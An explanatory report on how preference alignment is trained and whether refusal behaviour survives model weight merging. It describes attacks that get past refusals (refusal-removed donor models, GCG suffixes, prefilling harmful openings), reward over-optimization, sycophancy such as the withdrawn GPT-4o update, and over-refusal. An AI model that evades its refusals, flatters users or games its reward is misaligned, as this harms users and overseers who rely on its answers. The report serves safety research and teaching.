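# Preference alignment by fine-tuning, and whether it survives the merging of model weights

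## What preference alignment and weight merging are

Preference alignment is further training that makes a language model follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer, and refuse to help with something harmful. Weight merging builds a new model from existing ones by doing arithmetic on their internal numbers, without any training. People who merge models often start with one that its developer has already aligned, and ordinary merging has no step to preserve that alignment.

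### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities using its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. Mistral-7B, a model often used in merging research, has about seven billion weights.

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. The resulting pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training from the pretrained weights, using a much smaller and more specific set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or medical questions with answers.

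Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common alternative that uses less. It freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix it modifies, learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. For that matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 learns two matrices of 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is under 1% of the original. Their product has the same shape as the full matrix, so anyone can add a LoRA permanently to a model's weights or merge it like any other fine-tune.

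An aligned model is a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned, typically by showing it good answers to instructions and then training it on comparisons between answers. The comparisons make it more likely to produce the answer that people (or a model standing in for them) ranked higher. For example, if a user types "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?", an aligned model explains how to stop the process. A pretrained model may well answer too, but it may equally continue with three more questions in the style of a programming forum, because that is also a plausible continuation. If the user asks for an email that will trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, a pretrained model may write it, because it hasn't been trained to decline such requests. An aligned model should respond with a refusal, which is an answer that declines the request, perhaps with a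 sentence on why.

The refusal comes from the model's weights, not from a separate filter. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this in two pairs of models by copying weight matrices from the aligned model into its unaligned counterpart. The copying transferred refusal behavior. Most of the effect came from the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Hybrids that received only those layers recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as hybrids that received only the attention layers, which carry information between positions. Since copying weights can add refusal to a model, changing weights can presumably remove it, and merging changes many weights at once.

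### Merging models by arithmetic

In a merge, a program combines two or more models by computing a new value for each parameter from the old ones. It adds to a starting model, which may be pretrained or aligned, the changes from one or more fine-tuned models, called donors. To isolate a donor's changes, the program takes the donor's weights and subtracts those of a reference model, usually the one the donor was fine-tuned from. The resulting list of differences, one per parameter, is the donor's task vector. The person doing the merge multiplies each task vector by a mixing weight, λ, which sets how much of it is added to the starting model.

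If a parameter is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.56 in a donor fine-tuned from it for mathematics, the task vector has the value 0.06 at that position. With a mixing weight of 0.5, the merged model gets 0.53. A second donor, for programming, might have −0.04 at the same position, which at the same weight would lower the merged value to 0.51. Merging methods differ mostly in how they prepare the task vectors before adding them.

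A task vector from fine-tuning on mathematics contains both what the model learned about mathematics and any change the training made to its refusals, with nothing to mark which is which.

Papers use the word "base" inconsistently. Many use it for the starting model, and *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that already refuses harmful requests. Elsewhere, a "base model" is one that has had no alignment at all. A sentence such as "the merge was safer than its base" can therefore compare the merge with either an aligned model or an unaligned one, depending on the paper.

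Models can be merged only if they share an architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. They also need a common ancestor, for a reason explained in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them and adjusting their connections to match doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will have settled on unrelated orders, so averaging them combines unrelated weights, and the result is usually useless. Models fine-tuned from the same weights keep the order they inherited and also stay close together, which limits the harm from plain averaging. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the survey gives a bound of (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² on how far the averaged model's loss (its error on some set of data) can exceed the mean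 of the two models' losses. Here L measures how sharply the loss can curve, and halving the distance between the models cuts the bound to a quarter.

Consistent with this theory, *Model Merging* (2026) used only fine-tunes of Mistral-7B for the 27 models in one set of experiments, explaining that merging arbitrary models does not work. But the bound applies only to the data on which the loss is measured. A merged model's low loss on mathematics problems or ordinary text does not show how it will respond to a request for a phishing email.

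### Why people merge, and how often

Merging is attractive mainly because it takes few resources. Ma and colleagues describe the standard methods as needing almost none, since they use neither gradient steps (the repeated weight adjustments that make up training) nor training data. Needing only the finished weights matters as much as the saved computation, because many people who publish a fine-tuned model do not publish its training data. A merged model also takes no more computation to run than one of the models it was made from, whereas an ensemble, the older way of pooling several models, runs all of them and combines their predictions.

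Merging tools require little expertise. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit, has a graphical version. The mergekit community page on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, collects models that users have made with the toolkit.

Ma and colleagues write that public hubs host tens of thousands of merged models, but give no source. The best recent count is lower. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the metadata of all 2,556,240 model records they could retrieve from Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and traced which models descend from which. The resulting network of 685,139 models includes 14,455 merges (about 2%), 243,502 ordinary fine-tunes and 270,177 adapters, the category that includes LoRA. In an earlier study of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale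 and Kleinberg (2025) also found merges "considerably more rare" than the other kinds of descendant, but they give no number.

The figure of 14,455 is inexact because it can miss real merges and include models whose weights were never merged. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains that uploaders declare a merge by listing two or more parent models in the metadata, and the site infers the label from that list. A merge of three models is therefore missed if its uploader names only one parent or none. Wei and colleagues cite a vision-language model from Nvidia as an example of a merge. Its parents include an image encoder and a Qwen language model, which are different networks that were joined together rather than having their weights added position by position. Declared merges on the largest hub probably number somewhat over ten thousand, and an unknown number are undeclared.

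Merged models seem to get a larger share of attention than of uploads. Song and Zheng note that merges have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by benchmark scores. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of whether a model's family predicts its performance, 81 of the 143 models in one of the experimental sets were merges. The set isn't a random sample, but it suggests that merges are common among the models people compare. The number of models available to merge also keeps growing. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, reported more than two million public models on the site in 2025, including over 113,000 derived from the Qwen family.

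These donors often come with little documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card, the uploader's description of the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A person choosing a donor will often have no written record of how training affected its refusals.

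### Four things that could survive

The question is whether an aligned model stays aligned after a merge, and there are reasons to expect either answer. Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor have similar weights, so merging them changes the weights only a little and should preserve most of what the starting model could do. However, Ma and colleagues observe that the standard merging methods are designed to keep each donor's skill and stop the donors from interfering with one another, not to preserve alignment. A merged model could therefore lose its ability to refuse without anyone noticing.

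"Still aligned" is too loose to test, however. It covers at least four properties, and a merge can keep some while losing others.

One is refusal of plainly harmful requests. In a fixed-prompt test, a researcher gives the model each prompt from a harmful set once, unchanged, and counts how many it answers. The share answered is the harmful-response rate. Ma and colleagues ran such a test with 400 prompts. Before any merging, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model from Alibaba, answered 20% of them, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 17%. Adding a mathematics donor did not raise either rate. Adding a refusal-removed donor, a public variant altered so that it no longer refuses, raised the rates to as high as 61% and 54%, respectively.

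A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer if the user keeps trying. In an adaptive test, a researcher or a program therefore adjusts each prompt to the model under test until the model answers or the test reaches a set limit. Ma and colleagues attacked the mathematics merges with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. The Llama merge answered 12% of the prompts and the Qwen merge 40%. Without the attack, both had answered no more than 10%, so fixed prompts alone would have made them look equally safe.

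The merge does not account for all of that 40%. In a shorter run of the same attack, the Qwen model answered 48% before any merging, and its mathematics merges answered between 28% and 38%. The merged models inherited the weakness from the starting model. To tell whether robustness survived a merge, one has to run the same attack on the starting model, which in this case was not very robust.

Another property is willingness to answer harmless requests. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen Python process because the word "kill" looks dangerous is over-refusing, and a merge could make this better or worse. Over-refusal also affects how to interpret safety scores. Ma and colleagues point out that a model whose abilities were wrecked by a merge may refuse everything and so look safe, so they report scores for skills such as school mathematics next to every safety score. This detects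 a broken model, but a model can be good at mathematics and still refuse half of its users' harmless questions. Over-refusal therefore needs its own test, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Finally, merging may affect whether people still prefer the model's answers, judged by how helpful, clear and well written they are. Much of alignment training aims at this preference, which can change without any change in refusal. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) merges a model from before alignment with its aligned version to get more varied output while keeping the quality high. Its datasets cover translation, news summaries, everyday dialogue and story writing. The paper warns that the merged models may not keep all of the aligned model's safety behaviour, because their higher layers come from the unaligned model, and tells practitioners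 to test safety separately.

Published results on merging differ a good deal depending on which of these properties the researchers measured, and sometimes on which test of safety they chose. For example, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges each of two aligned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its pretrained version, increasing the pretrained share in steps. As that share grew, the safety score fell on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces toxic text. The score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper takes the flat WMDP score as evidence that merging releases no latent dangerous capability. That inference is fair within limits. WMDP measures what a model knows, and the aligned and pretrained versions of Qwen evidently know much the same. It doesn't measure whether the merged model would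 refuse to share that knowledge when asked.

The same paper argues that merging adds no new risk because such a blend is "inherently at least as safe" as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. This is a reasonable point about a determined attacker, but it is less help to someone who offers the merged model to the public and relies on it to refuse harmful prompts. "Inherently" also seems too strong. In the transplant experiments of *Localizing Safety Alignment*, adding more blocks from the aligned model sometimes made the hybrid refuse fewer harmful prompts. Copying whole blocks differs from blending every weight, but the result shows that a mixture of two models need not behave like something in between them.

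## Training a model on human preferences

Alignment training first uses demonstrations of good answers, then comparisons between answers, an order that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, describes how later developers added more rounds of training, data generated by other models and a wider choice of algorithms. The basic steps are still recognizable in current models, and each one changes the weights that people later merge.

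### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, each of which is a prompt x with a good answer y. People write some of these answers and stronger models write many of the rest. The training is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but developers usually count the error only on the answer, so that the model doesn't also learn to write the user's side of the conversation. The loss for one demonstration is

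L(SFT) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model assigns to token t of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes the purpose of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers well. Demonstrations teach this efficiently, but they only show the model what to do. Training penalizes any departure from the demonstration, whether it is a harmless synonym or a wrong drug dose, so the model learns little about which mistakes matter.

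Imitation can also stop helping once the model is about as good as its examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A development version of Ai2's open 7-billion-weight reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, lowered the average to 64.5. The team then paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained their model to favor the better answer in each pair, which raised the average to 72.9.

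### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The main argument for collecting comparisons is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Someone who couldn't write a good explanation of a tax rule can often tell which of two explanations is clearer. Comparisons also avoid a problem with numerical scores, which is that one annotator may give 7 out of 10 to an answer that another would give 5.

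Human judgments are expensive, so many developers now have a language model do the ranking. An AI judge costs little and works from the same instructions every time, but it has biases of its own, including one towards long answers. In about a fifth of the pairs that Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. For the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, the team therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores somewhat on mathematics benchmarks, but in informal tests the staff almost always preferred the shorter answers.

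The two answers also need to differ enough in quality. When the team upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the answers, training on the new data worked no better than training on the old set, averaging 55.4 on nine benchmarks against 55.5. They suspected that all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. Having weak models write some of the answers and always rejecting the worst one raised the average to 57.4. Adding pairs that always favor the 32-billion-weight Qwen model's answer over the 0.6-billion-weight model's raised it to 60.4. These added pairs are preferences only in a loose sense, because nobody judges the individual answers.

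### Fitting a reward model

InstructGPT's developers used their pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives back one number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer, which would produce next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a much older statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen answer:

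P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

L(RM) = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313, so training adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets wrong. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Developers usually shift the scores to average zero.

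The formula assumes that answers lie on a single scale and that raters disagree only by chance. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting difference in their scores is 0.41, and if 95% do, it is 2.94. The difference therefore reflects how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much the choice matters. Refusing a dangerous request and correcting a comma could produce the same advantage if the same share of raters preferred them.

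### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that the model π writes. The second part is a penalty for moving away from π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

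KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The average is again over answers sampled from π. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the model now gives an answer 7.4 times the probability it had before, the natural log of that ratio is about 2, and the penalty on that answer is about 0.2.

The reward term is meant to take the model beyond imitation. On its own, it would also reinforce odd text that scores highly by mistake, because the reward model was trained only on ordinary answers and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to those ordinary answers. It also helps to preserve what the model learned earlier and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt. InstructGPT's developers tried a third term, which kept training the model on some pretraining text during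 RL to prevent it from losing general abilities.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method today, judges how good an answer is by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. The model writes several answers, and the program compares each one's score with the group's average. Ettinger and colleagues used groups of eight. If three of the eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.375. Each right answer then counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, and the program raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. When all eight score the same, every difference is zero and the model can't learn from the group, so the team drops it.

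For tasks with checkable results, many developers replace the reward model's learned score with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. This is called reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. A fixed check has fewer errors to exploit than a learned score, but no such check exists for tact or for whether a refusal was warranted. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from their RL stage. They describe this as common practice and report that it caused neither over-optimization nor instability. However, most of their RL prompts used verifiable rewards, so their experience may not apply to training that relies entirely on a learned reward.

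### Direct preference optimization

RL with a reward model is complicated. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for the KL-penalized objective, developers can skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over answers written by π, of

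r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Now define a new distribution, which takes the old model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

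The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is π*.

In the formula for π*, a smaller β shifts more probability to answers with higher rewards. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the old model gives each a probability of 50%. The best model then gives the better answer a probability of 73% if β = 1 and 99.995% if β = 0.1.

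Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Writing π for the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

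L(DPO) = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

This is the reward-model loss with the language model's own log-probability ratios as the scores. Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, both log ratios were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. For the probability to reach 0.9, the gap between the log ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 22.

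The loss depends only on that gap. Log ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one would give the same 0.554, even though the chosen answer has become less probable. DPO can therefore lower the probability of both answers and move the model towards text that was in neither.

Ettinger and colleagues used a variant that divides each log ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so that a long answer doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens. They set β to 5, which isn't directly comparable to a β of 0.1 without this division. For an answer of 50 tokens, the two are equally strict, because 5/50 is 0.1.

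DPO is attractive mainly because it is simple. It needs only a fixed set of pairs and two copies of the model, one of them frozen. RL has to keep generating new answers, which takes more hardware. For their 7-billion-weight instruction model, Ettinger and colleagues used 16 GPUs for DPO and 64 for RL, 56 to generate answers and 8 to train on them. But RL gives the model feedback on its own current answers, including mistakes that nobody put into a dataset. Using both methods seems to work better than using either alone. On ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-weight reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 with RL added, 72.7 with DPO added and 74.1 with DPO followed by RL. These figures come from single evaluation runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

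### How refusals get in

A model learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals or reward them. Training it to be useful does not reliably teach it to refuse. Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 trained by RL directly from the pretrained model, with no SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested these models on the harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench. The harmful-response rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 55.7% after training on general tasks, 35.1% after training on mathematics and 10.3% after training on instruction following, so the effect depends heavily on the data. These rates reflect ability as well as willingness, because the judge, another language model, counted an answer as harmful only if it gave real help. A model that tried to comply but answered incoherently would not be counted as harmful.

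Developers therefore add safety data, usually at both the SFT and the preference stage. In SFT, they train the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. A preference pair also includes an answer the model should avoid. For the request to write a phishing email to a bank's customers, the chosen answer might be a refusal that offers to draft a fraud warning instead, and the rejected answer would be the phishing email.

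A model trained only on such examples could do well by refusing anything that sounds alarming. Developers counter this by adding harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, such as the question about killing a frozen Python process, with the explanation as the chosen answer and the refusal as the rejected one. These prompts should resemble the harmful ones in form as well as vocabulary. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds multilingual safety data from templates, includes harmless task requests because otherwise almost all the short task requests in its safety data would be paired with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse short requests.

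In the same paper, the model writes most of its own training answers. It writes three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus one refusal that a system instruction forces it to give. The forced refusal is presumably a candidate for the chosen answer to a harmful prompt and for the rejected answer to a harmless one. Because the answers are already in the model's style, training is less likely to change anything besides the decision to refuse.

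Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a language model and a list of written principles to judge which answers are better. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. This spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing text. People can also read and debate the written principles, whereas the standard behind thousands of individual human choices is hard to recover. But a model that misapplies a principle will do so consistently across the whole dataset.

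Latif and colleagues published a scoring rule of this type that makes explicit the balance between refusing and helping. An AI judge grades each answer from 1 to 5. For a harmful prompt, the grade g measures how much harmful help the answer gives, and the reward is (5 − g)/4. If the model shows its reasoning, the reasoning counts for a quarter of this reward. For a harmless prompt, g measures helpfulness, and the reward is (g − 1)/4. A model that refuses everything gets 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while a model that helps with everything gets the reverse. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, both models average 0.5, and only a model that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can score higher.

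### A fully documented recipe: Olmo 3 Instruct

Most developers of strong models publish little about their training data, but Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate models for Olmo 3 in late 2025, as it had for the earlier OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, in the following stages.

| Stage | Training data | From safety datasets | Safety score afterwards |
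|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 (5.1%) | 89.5 |
| DPO | 259,922 pairs | 26,671 (10.3%) | 89.9 |
| RL | 171,950 prompts | none | 87.6 |

The safety score is Ai2's own, and higher is safer. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT stage from a model they had already fine-tuned on their reasoning demonstrations, about 2.3 million prompts of which some 90,000 came from safety datasets. They found that an instruction model did better with this earlier training (47.8 against 44.5 on ten benchmarks). Subtracting the pretrained weights from those of the finished model therefore gives the combined effect of four rounds of training, only a small part of it about safety.

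The safety examples come from the public collections CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, in plain and disguised versions. The rest of the SFT data covers chat, mathematics, code, science, tool use and other skills. The RL prompts are for mathematics (64,000), general chat (about 50,000), precise instruction following (38,000) and code (20,000). For chat, a language model grades the answers. The published grading prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, and contains no reference to harm.

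For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team trained two SFT versions at different learning rates, merged their weights with MergeKit, and released the resulting weighted average.

Most of the models' refusal behavior seems to come from SFT. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight models after each stage, with one answer per prompt. On SORRY-Bench, the harmful-response rate fell from 39.0% in the pretrained model to 3.0% after the instruction SFT, and was 3.9% in the finished model. On AILuminate, another set of harmful prompts, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the rate, and the RL that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but not to its level after SFT. Ai2's own score did not fall after DPO at this size, but in the 32-billion-weight Instruct model it went from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 instruction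 model, which is older and much weaker, scores 91.1.

The model became somewhat less safe after this stage, even though a tenth of the data came from safety collections. Neither paper explains this. A possible reason is the rule that always prefers the larger Qwen model's answer. When the small model refuses a harmful prompt and the large one complies, the resulting pair trains the model to comply. It is worth checking the safety pairs separately when making preference data this way.

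Safety can also improve in the stages after SFT. When Ai2 extended the RL stage of its 32-billion-weight reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, using data with no safety category, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The order of the stages can vary. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows several open models through their training, gives the sequence for the 8-billion-weight Apertus 1.5 as SFT, RL, DPO and then a final alignment stage.

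### How the training goes wrong

The reward only approximates what people want, and enough optimization will exploit the differences. In this reward over-optimization, the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Developers can't detect this from the reward curve, so they need a second measure that isn't used in training. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on precise instruction following alone, the model's scores rose on an instruction-following benchmark but fell on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare the quality of chat answers. The model was satisfying the literal constraints but writing worse answers. Mixing in other tasks, including chat with a graded reward, prevented this. Runs on a single kind of task also reached higher training rewards than the mixed run but did no better on the benchmarks.

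DPO has no separate reward to monitor, but training can go too far in the same way. In the Olmo 3 experiments, AlpacaEval scores rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then levelled off or fell, while the score on a set of competition mathematics problems was still rising. The team therefore tunes the amount of preference data to find a compromise between tasks.

Sycophancy is a form of over-optimization in which the flaw in the reward comes from the raters. People tend to favor answers that agree with them or praise their work, so a reward model learns to score such answers highly, and RL makes them more common. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that both human raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o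 within days because the model was praising trivial messages and endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

Average preference scores are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because they come from the kind of judgment that causes it. Direct tests work better. A tester can ask factual questions, reply "Are you sure?" when the model answers correctly, and count how often it changes its answer. A tester can also submit the same essay twice, once with a note that the user wrote it, and compare the comments.

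Over-refusal usually suggests a problem with the safety data. Latif and colleagues cite the earlier project Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, where adding safety demonstrations made the models safer but also led them to refuse too many harmless requests. The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains models to refuse a narrower range of requests, uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts and has a classifier judge whether the model complied.

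The last common failure is the alignment tax, the drop in a model's abilities that alignment training causes. OpenAI used the term in the InstructGPT paper, after RL had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Extra training on pretraining text recovered much of the loss. Measuring the tax fairly requires comparing two models that differ only in the alignment data. Comparing the aligned model with the pretrained one isn't enough, because SFT also teaches skills, which can hide a loss.

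Ettinger and colleagues made several comparisons of this kind, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to a 100,000-example SFT set lowered the average on eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. Most of the drop came from a coding test, HumanEval, where the score fell from 23.2 to 14.0, or by about 15 of its 164 problems. Adding safety examples to reasoning demonstrations raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9, although the coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7. Removing the safety prompts from a set of DPO pairs lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0 and the coding score from 68.5 to 51.0. That last result deserves little weight, because adding more coding prompts to the same set also lowered the coding score, to 51.7. Judging by these experiments, moderate amounts of safety data do not consistently reduce general ability, but they may reduce coding ability.

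A good average score can also hide a loss in one area. During the RL stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct, the score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 79.6 to 87.3, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.7 to 14.1. This stage had no safety data, so the loss counts as alignment tax only if the term covers losses from everything developers do after pretraining, as some writers use it. Developers can reduce the tax by using the KL penalty, improving the mix of data, or averaging the aligned model's weights with those of an earlier version, which is a form of merging.

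## What alignment changes in the weights, and how later training undoes it

Alignment training can adjust every weight in a model, but researchers have traced much of its effect on refusals to the opening words of an answer, one pattern in the model's internal activity, and a few percent of the weights. They studied individual models rather than merges. Their results still help explain why ordinary fine-tuning, which people use to make the donor models for a merge, often weakens refusals even when the training data are harmless.

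### The opening words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The aligned models' refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

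The team then made the pretrained models start their answers with a phrase of this kind and let them continue freely. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of instructions that got harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline do not then comply. Alignment training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin its answers.

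To test whether training had taught more than that, the team computed the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models at each token of harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted its next words similarly. The team calls this shallow safety alignment.

The training objective allows it, because the probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

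π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃ … | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token, h₁, from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, but once h₁ appears, the model is as likely as before to continue with the rest. Standard training rarely changes the probability of that continuation. Human-written demonstrations don't begin with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would have followed.

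Shallow alignment should give little protection once a harmful answer has begun, and measurements are consistent with this. The aligned Llama model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and in 57.0% when it was prefilled with the first 40.

But different training can make alignment deeper. Qi and colleagues trained the same model further on 256 harmful prompts, often placing part of a harmful answer before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions. The earlier 57.0% fell to 4.5%. The harmful-response rate under GCG, the attack that appends a string to the prompt, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, while the model's AlpacaEval score dropped only from 51.8 to 49.5. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training material in stages. The staged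 version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers more strongly at almost every position. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The depth of a model's alignment therefore depends on how it was trained, and the Llama-2 result may not hold for newer models.

A model may also register internally that its answer is harmful, even deep into the text, while this has little influence on the next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the answer gets longer. The difference is clearest when one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much less clear at the words of the answer itself.

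### A direction in the activations

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer uses these numbers to calculate changes, which it adds to them. A direction is a pattern of change in which the numbers rise or fall in fixed proportions to one another.

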